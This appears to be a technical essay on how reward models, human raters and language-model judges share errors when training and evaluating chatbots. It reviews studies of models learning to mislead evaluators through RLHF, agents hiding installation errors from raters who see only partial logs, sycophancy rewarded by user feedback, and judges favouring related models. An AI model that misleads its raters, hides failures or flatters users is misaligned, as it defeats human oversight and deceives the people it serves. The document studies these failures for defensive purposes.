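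The team then trained its own reward models from both bases, using either of two non-overlapping preference datasets. The choice of dataset made little difference. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the bases narrowed early in training and then stabilized. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on a third model, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons.

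Preferring "love" to "freedom" is not a mistake, and one-word answers are far from normal chatbot use. But if the base model influences scores this persistently, two reward models trained on the same base will share some errors even when they are trained on separate comparisons. Using a different base for the held-out model should remove more of these shared errors.

### Degrees of independence

The table below lists the changes a developer can make to an evaluation, roughly from weakest to strongest. Each entry is for a case where the trained model wins again after the change.

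| Change | Explanation that becomes less likely | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | The policy gives good answers only to prompts from training | Raters or the reward model make the same mistakes on any prompt |
| New comparisons | The policy exploits accidents in one sample of choices | The same raters, or the same base model, produced both sets of errors |
| New raters | The policy learned the tastes of particular people | Similar people have similar habits, or follow the same flawed instructions |
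| New instructions | The policy exploits a rule or priority in the old instructions | Raters miss some faults whatever they are told to look for |
| New expertise or more time | The answers only look right to a hurried layperson | Experts have the same misconception, or the fault isn't visible in the answer |

A study can take one of these steps without taking the others. Anthropic trained its test PM on new comparisons but not on comparisons from new raters, and most of InstructGPT's final evaluation used new instructions but not new people. The size of each change matters too. Recruiting from the same two vendors is a smaller change than recruiting in other countries and professions, and an expert judging outside their field may be no better than a layperson.

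A developer can also learn from how the result changes between steps. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the score from an evaluator that shared all of the error $S$ rose by 1.8, while the target rose by only 0.9. If new raters shared half of that error's variance, their score would rise by about 1.3. If experts shared a tenth of it, their score would rise by about 1.0, close to the real improvement. A measured gain that shrinks as the evaluators become more independent suggests that some of it was shared error. If the gain doesn't shrink, either there was little shared error or the new evaluators still have it.

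The strongest changes cost the most. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal experts compared pieces of legal work, and those recruited through a data company typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. At $125 an hour and ten minutes per comparison, 1,000 comparisons would cost about $21,000. Lawyers from law firms took part without extra pay through their firms' pro bono programmes, but few developers can count on that.

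### What recent reports disclose

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns developers never to evaluate a system only with the reward model used to train it. It recommends held-out human preferences, external reward models, factual checks or prompts designed to provoke failures. These alternatives differ greatly in how independent they are of training, so readers need to know which one a developer used and what it had in common with training.

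*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a report on a model that researches questions and writes answers with citations, is unusually clear about what was held out. The developers kept the questions, grading criteria and reference material of three benchmarks out of training. A Qwen model supplied the training reward, while Gemini and GPT models graded the benchmarks. Three people also compared each of 30 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. By majority vote, the developers' model won 15 pairs on factual support, lost 7 and tied 8. The test was well separated from training but too small to settle much, since even if the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven, leaving out ties, would occur about 13% of the time.

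*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* describes the raters in its blind comparison as non-experts recruited internally, so the comparison added new raters without adding expertise. It also says the comparison was never meant to be a statistically powered benchmark. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) says that no human annotators helped build the dataset for reinforcement learning. It also says that its developers removed evaluation examples that overlapped with the training data, but this rules out only memorization.

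Apple has published large human evaluations with less information about the graders' independence. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained on human preferences, and reports that graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of those data. In a human evaluation, the model trained with reinforcement learning won 16 comparisons against the previous version for every 9 it lost. Neither figure shows whether the graders in the evaluation had also labelled training data. When Apple announced a third generation of models in 2026, it reported that in-house graders preferred the new server model on 64.7% of prompts and its predecessor on 8.7%. Apple lists the qualities they judged and the language groups, but doesn't say whether the graders had helped to train either model.

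*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers state how many people graded the answers, how they recruited them, the graders' qualifications and affiliations, and how well the graders agreed. If a model did the grading, developers should name it, describe any modifications and say whether they checked it against human graders. A developer reporting a win rate could give the same details in a short paragraph, and add whether any of the graders, instructions or base models were also used in training.

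## Which errors human raters catch and which they share

New raters expose a fault only if they notice it and rate the answer lower because of it. Researchers have tested which faults meet both conditions by asking people to compare answers that differ in one respect, and to judge answers the researchers already knew to be right or wrong.

### Faults that people mark down

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five habits of language models: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Ordinary comparisons can't show whether raters like these habits, because the answers also differ in other ways. For example, a rater may choose a longer answer because it contains more information, as longer answers often do. The team therefore made pairs of answers that differed, as far as possible, in only one habit.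 A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the habit, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared these two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

For each habit, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer. Four open reward models scored the same answers and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for lists.

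Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between the habits and the choices. It averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so the model clearly favoured the habits while people leaned slightly against them. The reward models' bias toward these habits is therefore mostly error that people don't share, and a win rate from new human comparisons can detect it.

The error still began with the training comparisons, which came from the same public collection for all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that collection, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. The reward models amplified this slight preference. When two answers differed only in jargon, the models favored the one with jargon much more strongly than people did.

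The 39.4% figure is probably somewhat too high. Participants could call a pair a tie, but the calculation treats any pair without a majority for the exaggerated answer as a preference for the plain one. A reward model that favoured the exaggerated answer in a tied pair therefore counts as disagreeing with people. Three votes per pair also leave a lot of noise.

### Faults that people let through

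Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people to 32.5% by retraining them on extra comparisons in which the worse answer had the unwanted habit. But for sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did, and retraining widened the difference. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so on the whole they didn't penalize it. Many developers would say the retrained models handled sycophancy better, even though they agreed with people less.

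Lay raters can also miss what a specialist would notice. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 components of empathic communication. Generosity alone wouldn't affect a win rate, because it would raise both answers' scores equally. But the study suggests that the crowdworkers responded more to the intent they perceived behind a message than to what it expressed. If so, both they and a new group of crowdworkers would favour a model that had learned to sound well-meaning.

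Even within one type of mistake, some cases are easier to spot than others. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of arguments that contained fallacies. They rated slippery slopes and appeals to the majority lower than hasty generalizations and false dilemmas. Training a policy on the choices of such people would discourage the first two fallacies more than the last two.

Some raters hardly read the answers. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowdworkers, who were screened in advance and offered a bonus for passing an attention check that was meant to be simple and visible. Only 24% passed. The paper concludes that crowdworkers are unsuitable for judging tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective criteria. Skimming does more harm than random voting, which would only pull a win rate towards 50%, because skimmers base their choices on what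 is visible at a glance, and other skimmers will see the same things.

Fabricated citations are a clear example. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, telling a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced requires checking the references, a laborious step that preference training tends to skip. Raters who don't look up the references will reward the fabrication in training and again in evaluation. The study names the experiment by Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result.

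### An experiment with known answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks in which they could score every answer without relying on the evaluators. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already established the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34 on average).

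The team trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the simulated reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest of the supplied tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

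Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

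The table covers 250 questions in each task. Approval is the share of answers that evaluators considered correct, and the error rate is the share they misjudged. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers they approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Correctness | Approval | Error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
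| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | Almost no gain | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Almost no gain | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | Almost no gain | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models had hardly improved. In the first case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers with more coherent arguments and more convincing support. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

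Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% in the first case, 76% in the second and 90% in the third), so a few gullible people didn't cause the result either. The statistical evidence was weakest for programming, where the p-value was 0.049 with only ten evaluators.

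Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than before. The earlier models therefore became misleading partly because their reward was flawed, not just because they were trained with reinforcement learning.

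### What the known answers add

Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 programs are correct, and that evaluators approve 80% of correct programs and 30% of faulty ones, so they approve 50. After the model is trained, they approve 62. One explanation is that 64 programs are now correct and the evaluators are as accurate as before. Another is that the number of correct programs is still 40, but the evaluators now approve half of the faulty ones.

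Hypothesis A (the model improved on the target) and hypothesis B (it improved only in what raters reward) both predict 62 approvals. They predict very different results when approvals of correct and faulty programs are counted separately. A developer who has only a win rate can't do this, because it requires knowing which programs work. Wen and colleagues had that information, and their results resemble what hypothesis B predicts.

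The evaluators judged answers one at a time, so the experiment measured approval rather than a win rate. Approval and win rate should usually rise together, because a rater who thinks a wrong answer is correct will tend to prefer it to one that looks wrong. Wen and colleagues note that developers who read a few answers themselves could also be misled in this way.

They also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could find the wrong answers that people missed. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets such a result as a failure of the probe to transfer from one case to another, which doesn't show that the model has no internal sign of the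 fault.

### How ordinary the training was

Wen and colleagues said they used a standard form of preference training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, neither reward model was given the passage when it scored answers, so its scores couldn't reflect whether an answer was correct. The policy was given only the beginning of the passage, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore learn to argue persuasively while hardly learning to answer correctly.

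Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes as the source of reward. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the whole passage explains most of the improvement. Even with the cut passages, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which suggests that the original pattern also depended on Llama 2 or its prompts.

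*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They add that common training software also truncates long inputs, and that they never directly rewarded deception of human evaluators.

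The reply reasonably defends studying flawed supervision, but it doesn't support the claim that the training was standard. The reading results show what can happen when the reward provides no check on whether an answer is correct and the policy can't find the correct answer. Developers can often avoid both conditions, and the corrected run suggests that a policy may then earn more reward by answering correctly.

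The critique leaves most of the human results intact. The evaluators did have the passage, and they still approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Their corrected model still answered 28% of the questions wrong, and their results don't show whether those errors would be easier or harder for people to catch than before.

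The critique applies less strongly to the programming results. The software cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But on LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The larger reasons for doubt about this task are that the reward was simulated and only ten people judged the programs.

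The evaluators also had only three minutes, enough for little more than a search for relevant lines, since a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed. With an hour, they would presumably have caught more errors. The models were small too, with about 7 billion parameters. A stronger model would answer more of these questions correctly, though its remaining errors might be subtler. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people and a training reward can share an error, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with current models.

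*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar divergence using different measures. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluators' top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language became substantially more common. The increases were smaller on questions about politics, such as 9.8% for weasel words and 4.1% for true but misleading statements. Whether a phrase is misleading is a judgement, so this is weaker evidence than a failed program.

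### Judging from a partial view

A rater may also lack information, however careful they are. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a model did. This is increasingly common, since raters don't see much of the work a model does when it browses the web or runs software.

Let $s$ be what actually happened and $G(s)$ its true value. The rater sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log, and has to guess what lay behind it. If $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability that the rater assigns to $s'$ after seeing $o$, the value the rater gives to the episode is

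$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

Lang and colleagues assume that raters use these apparent values to choose between observations, following the Bradley–Terry rule. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant, so the policy maximizes how good its behavior looks to raters.

One of their examples involves an agent that installs software. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the installation works half the time, and the agent can either report errors or hide them. Hidden errors do more damage because the user doesn't know to fix them. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, which has a value of −6, and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the software, which has a value of 0. The rater's expected value for an empty log is therefore −0.6.

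| What happens | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation works | A success message | 10 | 10 |
| It fails and the agent reports it | An error message | −2 | −2 |
| It fails and the agent hides it | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |

The true average value is 4 for reporting errors and 2 for hiding them. But the rater judges the value to be 4 for reporting and 4.7 for hiding, so training favours hiding.

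Measuring the win rate with new raters would repeat the mistake. Suppose they compare the two agents' logs from separate attempts. If only one agent succeeds, it almost always wins, and if both succeed, each wins half the time. If both fail, raters prefer the empty log to the error message about 80% of the time, because $\sigma(-0.6 + 2) \approx 0.80$. Overall, the agent that hides errors wins about 58% of comparisons, but it would win only about 38% if the raters could see everything that happened.

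Raters would choose better if they were more suspicious of empty logs. Once they think an empty log has more than a one-in-three chance of concealing a failure, they prefer an error message, and the agent no longer gains by hiding failures. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this task and found that the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

But suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a quiet installation is worth 10 but prints nothing when it succeeds. A rater who thinks there is only an even chance that the agent did anything will value the empty log at 5. If the agent adds a long log that the user doesn't want, the true value falls to 8, but the rater will prefer the long log to the empty one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they use the term deceptive inflation for the case of the hidden errors. Neither term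 implies that the agent intends to mislead anyone.

They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training on partial observations leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, provided that the truly optimal policy doesn't also look best to the raters. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent one. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened, counting underestimates as zero, and $E^-$ the average underestimate. Then

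$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Its $E^+$ must therefore be higher or its $E^-$ lower. In the first example, $E^+$ rises from 0 to 2.7.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Lang and colleagues regard their model of the rater as optimistic, because real people are less consistent than the Bradley–Terry rule implies. Their theory is about raters who lack information. It doesn't directly cover raters who lack time or skill, although an evaluator with three minutes to judge a long passage is in a similar position.

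If developers knew exactly what raters believed, they could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the training in four small tests. The agent chose the actual best action in three, but kept hiding errors in the fourth, an installation task. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the raters' choices couldn't be used to infer how they valued each case. Where feasible, developers can avoid this problem by showing raters more of what happened.

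### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

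The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people often don't penalize flattery.

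Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations and A/B tests. The offline evaluations generally looked good. In the A/B tests, a small number of users received the new model, and the company compared their reactions with those of other users through thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the new model.

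The A/B tests were partly circular because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to both the reward and the evaluation. Users' approval was good evidence that the update pleased them in the short term, but a more flattering model would probably have gotten their approval without being more helpful.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They judged it against the company's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, and against their own experience of earlier versions. But they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company chose favourable numbers from users over a vague objection from a few specialists, and later called this the wrong decision.

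Users eventually helped expose the fault. OpenAI says it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. Flattery that seems pleasant in one answer may become irritating or alarming over many conversations. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People can therefore share an error when they rate single answers but catch it when they see more of a model's behaviour.

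OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It planned to take expert testers' impressions more seriously and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. The sycophancy tests address this one fault, but blocking a release on qualitative grounds could also help with faults that nobody has yet thought to measure.

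Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well these changes worked, because neither statement includes figures from the A/B tests or the weight of the new reward. A legal inquiry may reveal more. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, for records on sycophancy, user retention and several other subjects.

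## When a language model is the judge

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. That model, or a closely related one, may also have written the example answers that the policy imitated and labelled the answer pairs used to derive its training reward. Training and evaluation can then share nearly all of the model's errors, including quirks that no human rater has.

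In the earlier best-of-16 example, a fresh evaluator's score rose by 1.8 and the target by 0.9. If the judge that supplied the reward also grades the result, its scores contain the error $e_1$ too. The measured gain is then 3.5, the same as the gain in training reward and about four times the real improvement.

### Reward models and evaluation metrics

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes reward models and automatic evaluation metrics as "two sides of the same coin". Both score the quality of generated text. Developers use reward model scores to train the policy and metric scores to evaluate it. Some programs have been used for both purposes. Researchers introduced BLEURT as a metric in 2020, tested it against human judgements of translations, and tried it as a reward model a year later. Developers also commonly use metrics to label the data that train reward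 models.

Despite this overlap, Gehrmann found that papers in each field rarely cite work from the other. Reward-model researchers have therefore overlooked some useful tools. CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, identified the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time on a reward-model benchmark, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better from Chinese to English, with 77% to CometKiwi's 59%.

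Another of Gehrmann's experiments gives a rough measure of shared error. Several language models judged whether articles supported their summaries, and matched the human labels 70–74% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 60% of the summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which come from different companies, agreed on 89%. When one of them disagreed with the human label, the other did too in about four cases out of five. Some of those labels may have been wrong, since human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Even so, adding a judge from another company helped much less than one might expect.

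Calling one model a reward model and another a metric doesn't make them independent. Gehrmann recommends that reward model and metric researchers share methods, but cites Goodhart's law to warn against using a reward model as a metric or a metric as a reward model.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias and named it by analogy with test-set leakage, in which test questions, rather than the judge's preferences, get into the training data.

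The model that generates the training data can be related to the judge in at least three ways. The two can be the same model. One can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so share much of their design and pretraining data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training could have passed on traits of other models. The trained student models then answered questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama compared the students' answers.

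Let $\text{WR}(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

where

$$\text{AVG}(i,j) = \frac{\text{WR}(i,i) + \text{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

The leakage score is the average percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its mean win rate under the two judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student. Gemini gave the same student 36.8%, so each judge favored its own student. The GPT-4o student's win rate under GPT-4o was 19.9% above its mean of 45.95%. The Gemini student's win rate under Gemini was 63.2%, which was 16.9% above its mean of 54.05%. Averaging the two percentages gives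 a leakage score of 18.4%.

Both judges compared the same answers, so differences in the students' quality can't explain the gap. The score doesn't show which judge was closer to the truth, so Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favoured its students most relative to these people's choices, and Llama favoured its students least.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both kinds of student. That might mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both overrated the same habits. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so it can't detect a bias they share.

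The table below gives average scores for Mistral students in further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge's preferences could reach the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, using different prompts | 22.3% |
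| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the judge wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge labelled pairs of answers for DPO | 5.2% |
| The student saw a few of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The bias barely weakened when it passed through an intermediate model. A developer who avoids training on the judge's own answers could therefore still train on text that carries its preferences. The score also rose with the proportion of training data that came from the related model, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

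The 5.2% for DPO is the most relevant result for preference training. Models trained on the judge's choices between two answers picked up much less of its preferences than models trained on answers the judge wrote. This should somewhat reassure developers who use a model only to label comparisons. But the experiment used a single round of DPO, and the work on overoptimization suggests that a policy may exploit a judge more when it trains for longer or in several rounds.

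Within a model family, smaller students usually showed more leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as format. The bias was weakest on mathematics questions and stronger on more open-ended tasks, such as writing and programming. It was also weaker in judgments based on completeness than in those based on fairness.

Much of the bias seems to come from the style and formatting of the answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges favoured their own students even though they did about as well as guessing when asked whether an answer came from their student. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart, however, was right 82% of the time.

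This makes leakage hard to fix by instructing the judge. In a separate test on comparisons that people had already labelled, warning GPT-4 against favouritism barely changed its bias towards related models (17.8 before, 18.3 after). Adjusting its verdicts with a held-out set of labelled examples reduced the bias to 7.3.

Real leaderboards show faint signs of leakage. AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than the human voters on Chatbot Arena did. Li and colleagues class Vicuna as distilled from the GPT series. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two leaderboards use different questions.

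### Self-preference

Researchers have also asked whether judges favour their own answers. A strong model may pick its own answers because they are better, so a high win rate doesn't settle the question. Recent studies therefore focus on cases where the judge's own answer was worse and measure how often the judge still picks it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that couldn't solve a question may also be unable to recognize the right answer. It would then vote for many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. Measuring self-preference therefore requires comparing how often the judge votes for its own poor answers with how often it votes for equally poor answers from another model.

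Their control replaces the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the same reference answer. Let $v_{\text{own}}$ be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference, and $v_{\text{other}}$ the probability that it votes for the other model's answer over the same reference. Self-preference on that question is

$$v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{other}}$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%. The older method would count the full 62.0% as self-preference. But Qwen also voted for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 42.7%, so self-preference accounts for the remaining 19.3 points.

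Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies. It accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 chose other models' inferior news summaries more often than its own inferior ones. The remaining bias was clearest on MMLU and among the larger Qwen models. For the open-ended tasks, other language models labeled which answers were inferior, so the control could have missed a preference that the judge shared with those models.

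This substantially corrects earlier claims about self-preference, but it does little to reduce the concern about circular validation, because a judge can share errors with the training signal without favouring itself. Qwen's 42.7% is also an error rate. If Qwen labelled the training pairs, it would often reward wrong answers that other models wrote, and it would reward similar answers again when it graded the trained policy.

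Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores ten judges gave their own answers with the scores they gave others' answers. Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once controls were applied.

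Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used a different design and found a consistent bias. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. It persisted when the judges had no scoring rubric, and telling them which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly.

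Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge, whereas Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed the author. Suppose a model believes that a certain drug is the best treatment. It will recommend the drug in its own answer and then rank that answer highly because it agrees with the recommendation. Ansari and colleagues' measure counts this as self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues' control largely removes it if another model made the same recommendation. It makes little difference to a developer whether the judge favors its own writing or just answers that match its beliefs, because the win rate rises in both cases.

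### Judges from the same family

To avoid self-preference, a developer might choose a judge that is a different model from the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested such judges from four open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge graded its own answers. The obvious measure of family bias, a judge's support for its own family compared with its support for the others, closely tracked the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95. Qwen, which wrote the best answers, had a measured bias of 16 points, and Yi, which wrote the worst, had none.

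Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much support each family's answers received from its own judge and from the other three. All four judges favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points. Adjusting for human annotators' verdicts, in cases where the two annotators agreed, did not reduce the effect.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, token for token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

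The average bias of 6.7 points exceeded eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval 2.0 snapshot. Changing which model families were on the judging panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, the judge also chose a different winner 55.4% of the time. They averaged the results from both orders to cancel this effect, which an evaluator who shows each pair only once cannot do.

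### Reranking and grading with the same judge

A judge that makes errors can still help improve a system. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) show this in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with search systems, where a judge grades how relevant each document is to a query. They used Umbrela, an open-source tool that prompts a language model to assign these grades, much as Microsoft does for Bing.

Their data came from a 2024 competition in which research groups submitted systems for finding documents to help a language model answer questions. Human assessors and Umbrela had both graded the documents. Dietz and colleagues scored each of the 60 best systems with NDCG, a measure that rewards a system for placing the most relevant documents near the top of its list and gives a perfect list a score of 1.

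On the original systems, Umbrela worked well as an evaluator. Its ranking of the 60 systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.84 with the ranking based on human grades. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as they disagree about more pairs. If $d$ is the share of pairs that they order differently, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = 1 - 2d$$

A tau of 0.84 therefore means that the rankings based on Umbrela's judgments and the human assessors' judgments put 8% of the pairs in opposite orders. That is roughly 140 of the 1,770 pairs that sixty systems form.

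Dietz and colleagues then sorted every system's list by Umbrela's grades, using the system's original scores to break ties. The systems improved according to the human grades, so a developer who wanted better search results would have been right to add this step.

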